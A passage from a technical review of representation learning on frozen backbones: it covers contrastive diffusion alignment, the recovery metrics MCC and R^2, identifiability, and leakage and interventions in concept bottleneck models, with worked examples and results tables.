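4. Each next value follows a distribution from the exponential family, which includes the Gaussian. Its log-density is $\sum_k \lambda_{i,k}(s_t, u_t)\, q_{i,k}(s_{i,t+1})$ minus a normalizing term. For a Gaussian, the functions $q$ are the value and its square, and the coefficients $\lambda$ set the mean and variance.
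5. The coefficients $\lambda$ change in enough different ways as the context changes. Raising both variances together fails this test.

### Contrastive diffusion alignment

The method that Sandilya and colleagues study is called contrastive diffusion alignment (ConDA). It works in three stages:

1. The researchers train a diffusion model on the videos and then freeze it. The model works on compressed images from the Stable Diffusion encoder.
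2. For each frame, they run the frozen model backwards for eight steps to find the latent vector $x_t$ from which it would generate that frame.
3. They train the small map $h$ on these vectors with a contrastive objective.

In the general form of the objective, frames with similar auxiliary values count as positive pairs and frames with distant values as negatives. The loss for frame $i$ is

$$\ell_i = \log \sum_{a \in A_i} e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_a)/\tau} \;-\; \log \sum_{p \in P_i} e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_p)/\tau},$$

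where $P_i$ contains the positives for that frame, $A_i$ contains all the frames in the comparison, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates them. Training minimizes the average of $\ell_i$ over all frames. A version called CEBRA uses this kind of loss, and the coordinatewise guarantee doesn't cover it. The guarantee applies only to the TCL and GCL versions, when they meet the conditions of the original theorems.

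All the test videos are simulated. Two sets come from CausalVerse: one shows falling objects, whose state is three positions and three velocities, and the other shows a robot arm, whose state is 25 numbers describing its joints, its gripper and the end of the arm. A third set shows Microduck, a two-legged walking robot whose state is three velocities, its height and two tilt angles. The auxiliary information is gravity and time for the falling objects, and time plus the position and velocity of a nearby object for the arm.

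The diffusion model can still generate video because its weights don't change. However, the researchers had trained it on the same kinds of video that they then analysed, so it isn't a general-purpose backbone with no prior exposure to these scenes.

### Everything recovered, but not one by one

MCC and $R^2$ measure different kinds of recovery. To compute MCC, researchers correlate every true variable with every learned number, find the one-to-one matching $\pi$ with the highest total, and average over the $d$ true variables:

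$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{d}\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{d} \big|\mathrm{corr}(s_i, z_{\pi(i)})\big| .$$

For $R^2$, a regression predicts a true variable $s$, or a block of them, from all the learned numbers at once. If the prediction is $\hat s$, then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s - \hat s)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)} .$$

Suppose a falling object's height $h$ and velocity $v$ are independent and each have variance 1. A representation that stores $h + v$ and $h - v$ allows perfect prediction of $h$ and $v$, so $R^2$ is 1. But each stored number has an absolute correlation of only 0.71 with either variable, so MCC is 0.71.

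The actual results have the same pattern. The table compares the TCL and CEBRA versions of ConDA with two earlier methods, iVAE and SuaVE. iVAE, the identifiable variational autoencoder, also uses auxiliary variables but learns by reconstruction. SuaVE is another causal representation method, which the researchers adapted to time series. The last column gives the score for the recovered causal graph, where 1 means every arrow is right.

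| Simulation | Method | MCC | $R^2$ | Graph (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling objects | ConDA, TCL | 0.694 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Falling objects | ConDA, CEBRA | 0.538 | 0.759 | 0.800 |
| Falling objects | iVAE | 0.714 | 0.998 | 0.977 |
| Falling objects | SuaVE | 0.438 | 0.600 | 0.711 |
| Robot arm | ConDA, TCL | 0.679 | 1.000 | 0.917 |
| Robot arm | ConDA, CEBRA | 0.587 | 0.753 | 0.889 |
| Robot arm | iVAE | 0.678 | 1.000 | 0.934 |
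| Robot arm | SuaVE | 0.574 | 0.768 | 0.858 |
| Walking robot | ConDA, TCL | 0.628 | 1.000 | 0.769 |
| Walking robot | ConDA, CEBRA | 0.493 | 0.695 | 0.507 |
| Walking robot | iVAE | 0.626 | 1.000 | 0.753 |
| Walking robot | SuaVE | 0.378 | 0.390 | 0.584 |

The GCL version did about as well as TCL, with MCC between 0.63 and 0.70, and it recovered the graph for the falling objects exactly. Both versions kept nearly all the information about the state, but the experiments don't confirm the coordinatewise recovery that the theorem describes.

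The simulations also don't meet all of the theorem's assumptions. The equations for the falling objects contain no noise, so the next state doesn't have the kind of density the theorem requires. An arm's joint angles determine where its end is, so the arm's 25 numbers can't vary independently within a step. The results are therefore evidence about how the method performs when its assumptions fail, rather than a test of the guarantee.

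iVAE did slightly better than TCL on the arm's graph and on MCC for the falling objects, and about equally well elsewhere. Sandilya and colleagues don't specify whether the earlier methods received the diffusion latents or the video frames, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. They don't claim that diffusion latents are the best starting point for recovering a state. Their argument is that someone who already has a video generator can add such variables without retraining it.

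### From variables to a causal graph

With the right variables, a causal graph over time follows from derivatives. Over a time step $\Delta t$, a falling object's height and velocity become

$$h' = h + v\,\Delta t + \tfrac{1}{2} g\,\Delta t^2, \qquad v' = v + g\,\Delta t .$$

The Jacobian of the new values with respect to the old ones is

$$\begin{pmatrix} \partial h'/\partial h & \partial h'/\partial v \\ \partial v'/\partial h & \partial v'/\partial v \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \Delta t \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

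The zero means that height doesn't affect later velocity, so the graph has an arrow from velocity to height but none back.

In the general case, the paper solves each variable's equation for its noise term $\eta_i$. Under conditions on smoothness and faithfulness (real effects don't cancel out), variable $j$ is a parent of variable $i$ exactly when $\eta_i$ depends on $z_j$. If the noise is added to the prediction, the derivatives of $\eta_i$ are the negatives of the prediction's derivatives, so researchers can use an ordinary prediction network.

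This requires coordinatewise recovery. For a representation that stores $a = h + v$ and $b = h - v$, the Jacobian becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 + \Delta t/2 & -\Delta t/2 \\ \Delta t/2 & 1 - \Delta t/2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

No entry is zero, so the graph would wrongly have arrows in both directions. Yet ConDA recovered the exact graph of the falling objects, even though its MCC was only 0.69.

The researchers first used the known true states to convert the learned numbers into estimates of each physical variable. With an $R^2$ near 1, those estimates are almost the true states, however mixed the learned numbers were. Recovering the exact graph therefore shows that the representation kept the necessary information, but not that its own coordinates reveal the causal structure. This conversion requires a simulator or labels.

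The researchers also gave the procedure part of the answer. For the falling objects and the arm, they used Lasso, a linear regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, instead of the Jacobian, and ran it on many random resamples of the videos. They supplied the arrow from each variable to its own next value and the true number of parents of every variable. For the falling objects, this gave six of the nine arrows in advance, so the procedure only had to choose one other parent for each of three positions, from five candidates. Guessing would get all three right once in 125 tries, so exact recovery in all five training runs is far better than chance, but the problem was small.

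Supplying the arrows also raises the F1 score, which combines the share of reported arrows that are real with the share of real arrows that the method reports. A method that got all three choices wrong would still score 0.67, and guessing would score 0.73 on average, slightly more than SuaVE's 0.71. For the arm, 25 of the 32 arrows were supplied. TCL's score of 0.917 means it found about 4.3 of the other seven on average, compared with 4.9 for iVAE.

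For the walking robot, Sandilya and colleagues did use the Jacobian, and they also tested predicted responses to commands. They restarted the simulator from the same state 100 times, commanded the robot to speed up, slow down or step sideways, and compared the result with a run without the command. The converted representation predicted the direction of the effect correctly for all four commands but often underestimated its size. After one second, a forward command had raised velocity by 0.046 in the simulator and by 0.028 in the model. A model trained on the true states was more accurate for forward and backward commands, so part of the error came from the representation. Because the commands were ordinary inputs to the prediction model and lay within the range of its training data, the experiment didn't test whether editing a learned variable changes the generated video correctly.

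### The same variables every time, or the right ones

*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) separates two guarantees that are often both called identifiability. A representation is statistically identifiable if every best-fitting training run produces the same one, up to a simple transformation. It is structurally identifiable if the representation those runs produce matches the true variables. In the first section, model A stored the positions of two balls and model B stored their midpoint and the gap between them. If training always led to model B, its representation would be statistically identifiable, but it wouldn't recover the positions.

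The definitions of statistical and structural identifiability both allow an error $\epsilon$. Let $f$ and $f'$ be the representations from two runs and $s$ the true variables. Statistical identifiability requires $\lVert f - T(f') \rVert \le \epsilon$ for some allowed transformation $T$, and structural identifiability requires $\lVert T(f) - s \rVert \le \epsilon$ for some such $T$.

The statistical version requires much weaker assumptions about the world. Nelson and colleagues prove that if a network's final outputs are identifiable, an earlier layer is nearly identifiable up to rotation, reflection and shift. If the later layers stretch or shrink distances by at most a factor of $1 + L$, the error bound is proportional to $\sqrt{2L + L^2}$. This square root is 0.14 for a distortion of 1%, 0.46 for 10% and 1.73 for 100%, so the bound is small only when the later layers nearly preserve distances.

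Ordinary linear ICA can then remove the rotation, provided the features aren't Gaussian. It rescales the features to be uncorrelated with equal variance, then chooses the rotation that makes them least Gaussian. To test this, the researchers compared pairs of networks that differed only in their training run. For Pythia-160M, a small language model, the average mismatch was 0.219 of the representation's diameter with the best reordering of coordinates and 0.150 with the best rotation. ICA, which doesn't use any comparison between the two runs, reduced the mismatch to 0.202, closing about a quarter of the gap between those figures. On MAE image models, it closed up to 59% of the gap.

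Structural identifiability also requires that the true variables be independent and non-Gaussian, that the model reconstruct its input perfectly, and that the process turning variables into images roughly preserve distances. Moving a white square sideways on a black background meets the last condition, because a small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is. On four benchmarks, two of them simulated rooms and one made of real photographs of a robot, applying ICA to a plain autoencoder improved how well each learned number isolated one true variable, raising the score from 0.39 to 0.65. On the photographs, the score rose only from 0.42 to 0.44.

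Nelson and colleagues also applied ICA to a real frozen foundation model, OpenPhenom, which encodes microscope images of cells. They trained a classifier to tell cells with an edited gene from untreated ones and tested it on plates of cells not used in training. The table shows AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random edited sample above a random untreated one, for three of the six genes.

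| Gene | Original features | Rescaled | Rescaled, then ICA | Rescaled, then random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIF3H | 0.682 | 0.724 | 0.749 | 0.725 |
| MTOR | 0.663 | 0.690 | 0.705 | 0.679 |
| PLK1 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.815 | 0.792 |

ICA beat the random rotation for all six genes. All rotations contain the same information, but the classifier splits the data on one feature at a time, so it works better when a useful quantity has its own feature. The gains over rescaling alone were small, between 0.004 and 0.025. The new coordinates are more useful, but the true biological variables are unknown, so these results don't show that the coordinates are structurally identified.

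This distinction reveals a gap in ConDA's evidence. The TCL version's MCC varied by at most about 0.005 between training runs, but two runs can mix the variables differently and still get the same score. Checking whether the runs agree requires comparing their representations directly.

### When recovery scores mislead

The scores rest on assumptions. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) reviewed 62 papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA and found that 25 used MCC and 9 used $R^2$. They then built representations with known faults and checked whether the scores detected them.

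In one of their examples, adapted here to the two balls, a scene has three variables with variance 1. These are the brightness of the light, the red ball's position and the blue ball's position. The light is independent of the balls, whose positions have correlation $\rho$. A faulty representation stores the brightness correctly, but its other two numbers both hold the sum of the positions. Each sum has a correlation of $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ with either ball's position, so

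$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{3}\left(1 + 2\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}\right).$$

If the balls move independently, the representation has an MCC of 0.80 and an average $R^2$ of 0.67. If a spring keeps them close together and their correlation $\rho$ is 0.9, the same representation has an MCC of 0.98 and an average $R^2$ of 0.97. In both cases, it contains no information about the gap between the balls. If someone moved one ball to the left and the other equally far to the right, none of the representation's three numbers would change. A high score therefore doesn't show that the representation captures interventions that break the usual correlation, which is where a causal variable is supposed to help.

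MCC can also be too low. The usual version measures linear correlation, but the ICA theorem allows each variable to have a warped scale. If a learned number is the cube of a standard Gaussian variable, it satisfies the guarantee, but its correlation with the variable is only 0.77. Some of ConDA's shortfall could therefore come from warped scales instead of mixing. A rank correlation, which is unaffected by such warping, would help separate the two.

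Random numbers can get a high MCC when there are few samples. Noise reached 0.83 when the representation had as many dimensions as there were true variables and half as many as there were samples. ConDA's smallest test set has 540 videos, so this probably doesn't explain its scores. But it is a serious risk for language models, whose layers have thousands of dimensions and whose labelled test sets may contain only a few hundred examples. Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting a random representation's score alongside the real representation's score. $R^2$ on held-out data stayed near zero for noise, but it doesn't measure whether a representation keeps the variables separate.

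### Concept directions from pairs of texts

Text has no simulator that provides the true state, but writers and editors constantly produce versions of texts that differ in a few respects. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) introduced sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from the differences between a language model's embeddings of paired texts. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) states that the method is guaranteed to recover the concepts that vary, up to order and scale, if the pairs reflect sufficiently diverse changes. The method does not require the number of these concepts to be specified in advance.

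Sparsity can make it possible to recover a concept's direction even when no pair of texts differs in that concept alone. Suppose changes in sentiment, topic and formality each move the embedding in a different fixed direction. Some pairs differ in sentiment and topic, others in topic and formality, and others in sentiment and formality. The embedding differences within each group span a plane. If three directions are to describe every pair using only two at a time, each direction must lie where two of these planes meet. The sentiment–topic and topic–formality planes meet along the topic direction, so the method can find it even though topic never changes alone.

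An auxiliary variable or a set of text pairs can only separate variables that change in different ways across the data. If sentiment and topic always change together, the method recovers a combination of the two, and a person who labels it "sentiment" and uses it to steer the model will also change the topic.

How much separation a user needs depends on the task. The 2026 paper suggests that blockwise recovery may be enough for steering a model, since related concepts can share a group of numbers, but that editing a particular piece of knowledge needs coordinatewise recovery. The paper calls for experiments to test these proposals.

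### Whether a backbone keeps every variable

All the ICA guarantees for frozen features depend on injectivity. This is fairly plausible in a diffusion model for whatever is visible in the frame, because the latent vector must contain enough information to regenerate it. But a single frame doesn't show everything. Two balls at rest look the same whether the spring between them is stiff or soft, and a photograph of a falling object doesn't show its speed.

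ConDA computes one latent vector per frame, yet its $R^2$ was 0.998 for the falling objects, whose state includes velocity. Speed must therefore have been predictable from a single latent vector. Perhaps an object's height indicated how long it had been falling, or the diffusion model's conditioning supplied extra information. Sandilya and colleagues don't discuss this, though they leave partially observed systems to future work.

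Injectivity is less plausible for backbones such as DINO, whose training rewards similar features for differently cropped and recoloured copies of an image. A model can meet this objective perfectly without keeping the exact colour. This may explain why *Oh-A-Dino* found the colour information in DINO features unreliable. A language model's embedding of a whole text may likewise lose details that its training didn't reward.

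Losing a variable that doesn't affect the others does little harm. For example, a method can still recover the red ball's position if the backbone discards its colour. But if the features don't contain the spring's stiffness $k$, the remaining variables violate the theorem's assumption that each variable's next value varies independently. The spring changes the two velocities by equal and opposite amounts proportional to $k$, so when $k$ is unknown, a surprisingly large change in one velocity predicts an equally large change in the other.

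A feature can also be injective but useless in practice. Suppose one feature equals the ball's position, and another equals the position plus 0.001 times its colour. Subtracting the first from the second and multiplying by 1,000 recovers the colour, but also makes any numerical error 1,000 times larger. Under the distance condition of Nelson and colleagues, which is stricter than injectivity, this is an extreme distortion.

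On simulated data, researchers can test for missing information by predicting each true variable from the frozen features before training any map. A low $R^2$ for one variable on held-out data, even with a flexible regression, suggests that the features retain little or no information about it. MCC is unsuitable for this test. The version that Joshi, Saulus and colleagues tested averages only over matched pairs, and a representation that had lost nine of ten variables received a perfect score. On real data, the test works only for variables that someone has measured.

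Some uses don't require recovering the hidden variable. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, consider people who answer moral questions according to unrecorded values. Without identifying those values, their method uses a frozen representation to work out which predictions remain possible in a population with a different mix of values, then chooses the predictor with the best worst-case performance. On a test with coloured digits, where the link between colour and label reversed after training, it reached 76% accuracy while standard methods fell to around 10%. It still assumes that simple functions of the frozen features can estimate the hidden values and their effect on the answer, so it too fails if the backbone has discarded the relevant information.

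## Concept bottleneck heads and the leakage problem

The methods in the previous section learn numbers first, and people work out afterwards what they mean. With a concept bottleneck, someone first writes a list of concepts, such as "red wing" and "long tail" for photographs of birds. A small network learns to score each concept from a frozen backbone's features, and a second small network predicts the species from those scores alone.

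### Two stages

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) gave the design its name. If $h$ is the backbone's feature vector for an image $x$, the head computes

$$\hat c = g(h(x)), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c),$$

where $g$ returns $k$ concept scores and $f$ turns them into a prediction. The predictor $f$ is usually linear, so each species gets a weighted sum of the scores and a person can see how much "red wing" added to the total. A person can also intervene on a concept. If the model gives "red wing" a score of 0.1 and the wing is plainly red, the user replaces the score and lets $f$ recompute the answer.

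There are three ways to train the two stages. In independent training, $f$ learns from the true concept labels and never sees the scores from $g$. In sequential training, $g$ learns first and $f$ then learns from its scores. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimize

$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_c(\hat c, c) + \mathcal{L}_y(\hat y, y),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_c$ penalizes wrong concept scores, $\mathcal{L}_y$ penalizes wrong answers, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. In the 2020 experiments, all three versions made about as many errors on the task as standard networks without a bottleneck.

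### Concepts without hand labels

Labelling concepts by hand is expensive. CUB, the usual test set, has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, each annotated with 312 yes-or-no attributes. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to avoid hand labelling.

One option is to give a language model such as GPT-3 the class names and ask it for descriptive features. A vision-language model such as CLIP can then score how well an image matches each feature. It encodes the image and a phrase such as "red wing" as vectors and computes the cosine of the angle between them. These similarities can serve as training targets for $g$, so the backbone doesn't need to understand text.

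Another approach starts from the features and names them afterwards. A sparse autoencoder learns many directions and expresses each feature vector as a combination of only a few of them. When the autoencoder is trained on CLIP's image vectors, each direction can be named with the phrase whose text vector is closest to it. The name is only the best match in a vocabulary, so it may describe the direction poorly.

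The two-stage formula can also be applied to text. For a product review, $h$ would come from a language model and the scores might be "mentions price" or "complains about delivery". Researchers also train sparse autoencoders on language models' features, but usually to steer the model by changing one direction. The rest of the vector passes through as before, so such a model has no bottleneck. Tapli and colleagues tested only image classifiers, so their results can't show how much accuracy a language model would lose with a strict bottleneck.

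### Accuracy, even with nonsense concepts

The fairest comparison for a concept head is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained directly on the same frozen features. The table gives the percentage accuracy that Tapli and colleagues report on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The last three columns use concept scores from different vision-language models.

| Backbone | Linear probe | Bottleneck, SigLIP | Bottleneck, CLIP | Bottleneck, SAIL |
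|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.3 | 90.1 | 89.2 | 85.6 |
| DINOv2 | 92.7 | 91.7 | 92.2 | 89.3 |
| Franca | 94.1 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 88.4 |
| Perception Encoder | 96.6 | 96.1 | 95.8 | 93.6 |

The bottleneck loses 0.4 to 1.2 points with SigLIP and 3.0 to 5.7 with SAIL. The loss can be much larger on harder tasks. On Places365, which has 365 kinds of scene, the ResNet-50 probe reached 47.3% and the SAIL bottleneck 35.4%. Distillation also helped these heads, since $f$ learned to match the probe's outputs as well as the true labels. Without distillation, the two SAIL results for ResNet-50 would have been about 3 and 2 points lower.

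High accuracy is weak evidence that a head uses its concepts. Tapli and colleagues replaced the concept list with random strings of letters, and then with terms from Roman law. A head with two linear stages still classified more than 85% of ImageNet100 correctly.

A small example shows why. Suppose the backbone returns two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and two meaningless concepts have the scores $s_1 = h_1 + h_2$ and $s_2 = h_1 - h_2$. A linear predictor can recover $h_1$ as $(s_1 + s_2)/2$ and $h_2$ as $(s_1 - s_2)/2$, and then classify as if the concepts weren't there. In general, if $W_c$ holds the weights of the first stage and $W_f$ those of the second, then

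$$\hat y = W_f W_c\, h = W h,$$

which is a linear probe. With enough scores, the names on them make almost no difference.

As a remedy, the researchers put a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero, between two layers inside $g$. Using random strings as concepts then lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by roughly 25 points. This is a clear improvement, but the head still gets about 60% with meaningless concepts, when guessing would get 1%. The similarity between an image and a random string is still computed from the image, and 2,500 such similarities contain a good deal of information about what the image shows.

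Tapli and colleagues also propose a check that needs no training. They take the 100 highest concept scores for each image, convert them to shares that add up to 1, and compute the entropy, which is low when a few concepts dominate and can be at most 4.61. On ImageNet100, the entropy averaged 3.66 for GPT-3's concepts and 4.57 for random strings. On CUB, however, it averaged 4.31 for human-written attributes and 4.55 for random strings. SAIL's scores were evidently only a little more selective for real properties of birds than for random strings, which is a reason to distrust automatic labels for fine details.

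### How a score carries more than its name

Even a score with a sensible name can carry information that the name doesn't cover, which is called leakage. Suppose two species both have red wings, and a jointly trained model gives the first a "red wing" score of 0.62 and the second 0.68. Rounding at 0.5 gives the correct concept label for every bird, but a predictor with its threshold at 0.65 can tell the species apart from this score alone. The training loss encourages leakage because the small difference in scores barely raises $\mathcal{L}_c$ but lowers $\mathcal{L}_y$.

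The user sees the explanation "red wing, therefore the second species", which does not explain the prediction because the first species also has red wings. Corrections also go wrong. The usual way to mark a concept as present is to set its score to the 95th percentile of its training scores, which here is 0.68. Confirming that a bird of the first species has red wings therefore changes the prediction to the second species.

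In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) classified small pictures of clothing into ten classes using eight broad concepts, such as "tops" and "shoes". The concepts can't separate a T-shirt from a pullover, and a linear predictor given the true concepts got 60% right. An ordinary bottleneck model using predicted concept scores got 91.2%, close to the 92.7% of a network without a bottleneck. So at least 31 percentage points came from information in the scores beyond the concepts. When the researchers replaced the scores with the true values, accuracy fell back to about 60%.

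Two bottleneck models that rounded every score to 0 or 1 stayed below 60% on the same task. Rounding prevents this kind of leakage because 0.62 and 0.68 both become 1.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define leakage by comparing a learned score with the true concept. Their measures use the entropy $H(y)$, which is the uncertainty about $y$, and the mutual information $I(a, y)$, which is how much of that uncertainty disappears for someone who knows $a$. The concepts-task leakage of concept $i$ is

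$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

It is positive when the score reveals more about the answer than the true concept does. Interconcept leakage compares concepts in pairs. It uses the mutual information of two quantities $a$ and $b$, scaled by their entropies:

$$N(a, b) = \frac{I(a, b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}.$$

The leakage between concepts $i$ and $j$ is then

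$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\ N(\hat c_i, \hat c_j) - N(c_i, c_j)\big),$$

which is positive when two scores reveal more about each other than the true concepts do. Averaging over concepts gives one CTL and one ICL value for the whole model.

Suppose the two red-winged species are equally common and only the second has a long tail. Knowing that a bird has red wings doesn't help distinguish them, but the model's score of 0.62 or 0.68 identifies the species. The score therefore adds 1 bit of information out of a possible 1, so the CTL of "red wing" is 1. Having a long tail does identify the species, so if the model scores "long tail" accurately, its CTL is 0. The average CTL of the two concepts is 0.5.

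The measures should predict how the model behaves when a person supplies the true concepts. Parisini and colleagues feed every true concept to the model's own predictor and compare its accuracy with that of a new predictor trained on true concepts. In the bird example, suppose the model's predictor uses only the second decimal of "red wing". With the true values, that digit is the same for every bird, so the predictor gets 50% right. A new predictor would learn to use the tail and get 100%, so the shortfall is 50 points.

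Ordinary accuracy does not reveal such failures. The researchers trained two models on simulated pictures of coloured shapes, and both scored 100% on the concepts and on the task. However, one had a shortfall of 67 points and the other had none. CTL and ICL ranked the two models correctly.

Across eight settings, six of them synthetic, the correlation between CTL and the shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 and was statistically significant each time. ICL predicted the shortfall slightly less well, with correlations from 0.41 to 0.86. On CUB, the correlations were 0.72 for CTL, 0.67 for ICL and 0.44 for an older measure, the oracle impurity score. On photographs of skin lesions, the correlation for CTL was only 0.49, so it accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the shortfall. A high CTL is a good warning that corrections will go badly, but it doesn't precisely predict how badly.

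In the same experiments, raising $\lambda$ reduced leakage, though never to zero, and with $\lambda$ above roughly 10 the models often failed to learn the task. Concept scores that could hold more extra information also leaked more. Unbounded scores leaked more than probabilities, and both can take more than the two values of a yes-or-no concept. Leaving out a concept the task needs also encourages leakage. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. If the choice depends on whether the cancer has spread and no concept covers that, the model may learn to encode the information in "tumour grade", and a doctor who corrects the grade will then unknowingly change the information about spread.

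### Forcing a real bottleneck

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025; ICLR 2026) traces leakage to the definition of the model. Training requires each score to contain everything about its concept but doesn't prevent it from containing other information. In the worst case, one score could encode the entire image and still satisfy the concept loss perfectly.

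Their remedy adds the missing requirement. Let $z_j$ be the number from which the model predicts concept $j$. They want $I(Z_j; X \mid C_j) = 0$, meaning that someone who already knows the concept learns nothing more about the image from $z_j$. With Gaussian noise on $z_j$, this becomes a simple penalty,

$$\gamma \sum_j \big(z_j - t(c_j)\big)^2,$$

where the target $t(c_j)$ is 3 if the concept is present and $-3$ if it is absent. Before the sigmoid function squeezes them into the range from 0 to 1, the scores 0.62 and 0.68 are 0.49 and 0.75. The penalty pulls both towards 3, and the gap that revealed the species shrinks.

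The penalty also solves a problem with user corrections. A score of exactly 1 would require an infinite $z_j$, so earlier models used percentiles instead. With the penalty, a user who marks the wing as red sets $z_j$ to 3, the value that training has tied to red wings.

Almudévar and colleagues make a strong argument about what the original loss omits. But a head that satisfies the new constraint can use only the information in its concepts, so it would stay near 60% on the clothing task.

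### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, starts from this cost. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model that never leaks will be inaccurate, and few people will use it. The paper proposes to keep the extra information but control where it goes. It calls leakage benign if two conditions hold, where $R$ is the part of the representation that corrections don't touch and $\bar C_i$ is the part that a correction of concept $i$ changes:

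$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C), \qquad I(Y; \bar C_i \mid R_i, \hat C_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i}).$$

The first condition, sufficiency, is that $R$ contains everything useful that the concepts miss. The second, localization, is that whatever concept $i$ adds to the other concepts is in the part a user can change.

To encourage both, training adds an intervention loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$, which penalizes wrong answers after replacing all the concept scores with their true values and leaving $R$ unchanged. This encourages the predictor to rely on the scores, because they are often exactly right during training.

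The main experiment used CUB with only 22 concepts. A hybrid model with 22 named scores and 500 unnamed numbers reached 73.3% accuracy, while a model that hardly leaks reached 47.6%. The two predicted concepts about equally well, and corrections helped the hybrid more. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models' linear predictors. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, close to the 4.5 shared by two training runs of the low-leakage model. When the hybrid was trained without the intervention loss, the average fell to 2.0.

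Another test trained an ordinary network without a concept loss, but fed true concept values into 22 of its neurons through $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$ during training. The neurons learned to predict those concepts with an AUC of 0.81, where guessing gives 0.5. Evidently, the intervention loss can make the neurons that users will correct represent the intended concepts.

The comparison of weights is less convincing. Five hundred unnamed numbers with small weights can together outweigh five named scores with large ones, and the accuracy gap of 26 points suggests that they often do. The defence shows that a leaky model can respond well to corrections, but it doesn't resolve the original complaint that a person can't tell from the 22 scores what the model will answer. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete list can't fully explain a good answer in any model, and that the same partial explanation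 is worth more when the model is accurate.

### Corrections that hurt along the way

The intervention loss covers the case where a user corrects every concept, but few users will check fifty. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), study what happens when someone corrects only some of the concepts.

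Errors in concept scores can cancel, in which case correcting only one of them makes the prediction worse. Suppose the predictor adds the scores for "red wing" and "red tail", whose true values are 1 and 0. The model's scores are 0.6 and 0.4, so the total is correct at 1. Correcting the wing score raises the total to 1.4, and correcting the tail score too brings it back to 1.

Verghese and colleagues prove that the two conditions for benign leakage, localization and sufficiency, don't rule out harm. For any positive ε and M, there is a case in which localization holds exactly, sufficiency fails by less than ε, and correcting the concepts raises the average squared error by more than M. This can happen because the conditions describe what the representation contains, while the harm depends on how the predictor responds to combinations that were rare in training. The theorem doesn't show how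 common such cases are.

To measure how common this is, they trained hybrid models on CUB with 80 different lists of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With the intervention loss, correcting all the concepts reduced the average error slightly, as intended. But in 91.2% of the orders, the model did worse at some point than with no corrections at all.

They then added a second loss that penalizes any single correction that makes the answer worse:

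$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\ \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S\big)\big],$$

where $\ell_S$ is the task loss after correcting the concepts in $S$, and $i$ is one more concept. This lowered the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and cut the average harm at the worst stage from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy before any correction stayed at about 78%.

Half of the orders were still harmful at some point, but by then the harm was very small. The random orders are also unlike real use, since a person would start with the concepts that look wrong or matter most. Less complete concept lists had more harmful orders, so the problem is worst where Espinosa Zarlenga recommends leakage.

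### Side channels and residuals

The 500 unnamed numbers in the hybrid model are a side channel, an open route around the concepts. Concept embedding models build the route into each concept. They learn two vectors per concept, $\hat c_i^+$ for present and $\hat c_i^-$ for absent, and pass on the mixture

$$\hat c_i\,\hat c_i^+ + (1 - \hat c_i)\,\hat c_i^- .$$

A user's correction sets $\hat c_i$ to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. But both vectors depend on the image, so the selected one can still carry information about the species.

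A side channel also goes stale after a correction. If the unnamed numbers reflect the model's belief that the wing is brown, they will continue to do so after the user has marked it red. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, update them together. Their model treats the concepts $z_c$ and the unnamed residual variables $z_r$ as jointly Gaussian, with a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that it predicts for each image. After a correction, the residual variables get the new mean

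$$\mu_r + \Sigma_{rc}\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\big(z_c^{\text{new}} - \mu_c\big).$$

With one concept and one residual variable, each with variance 1, and a covariance of 0.6, raising the concept from $-1$ to 2 raises the residual variable by $0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers before any corrections, as Marcou and colleagues report it. The animal photographs come from AwA2, which has 50 classes.

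| Model | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Concept scores rounded to 0 or 1 | 47.9 | 68.2 |
| The same, with correlated concepts | 49.0 | 68.4 |
| Concept embeddings | 64.8 | 91.9 |
| 20 residual variables | 68.2 | 91.8 |
| No bottleneck | 64.8 | 92.5 |
| True concepts, linear predictor | 84.9 | 76.2 |

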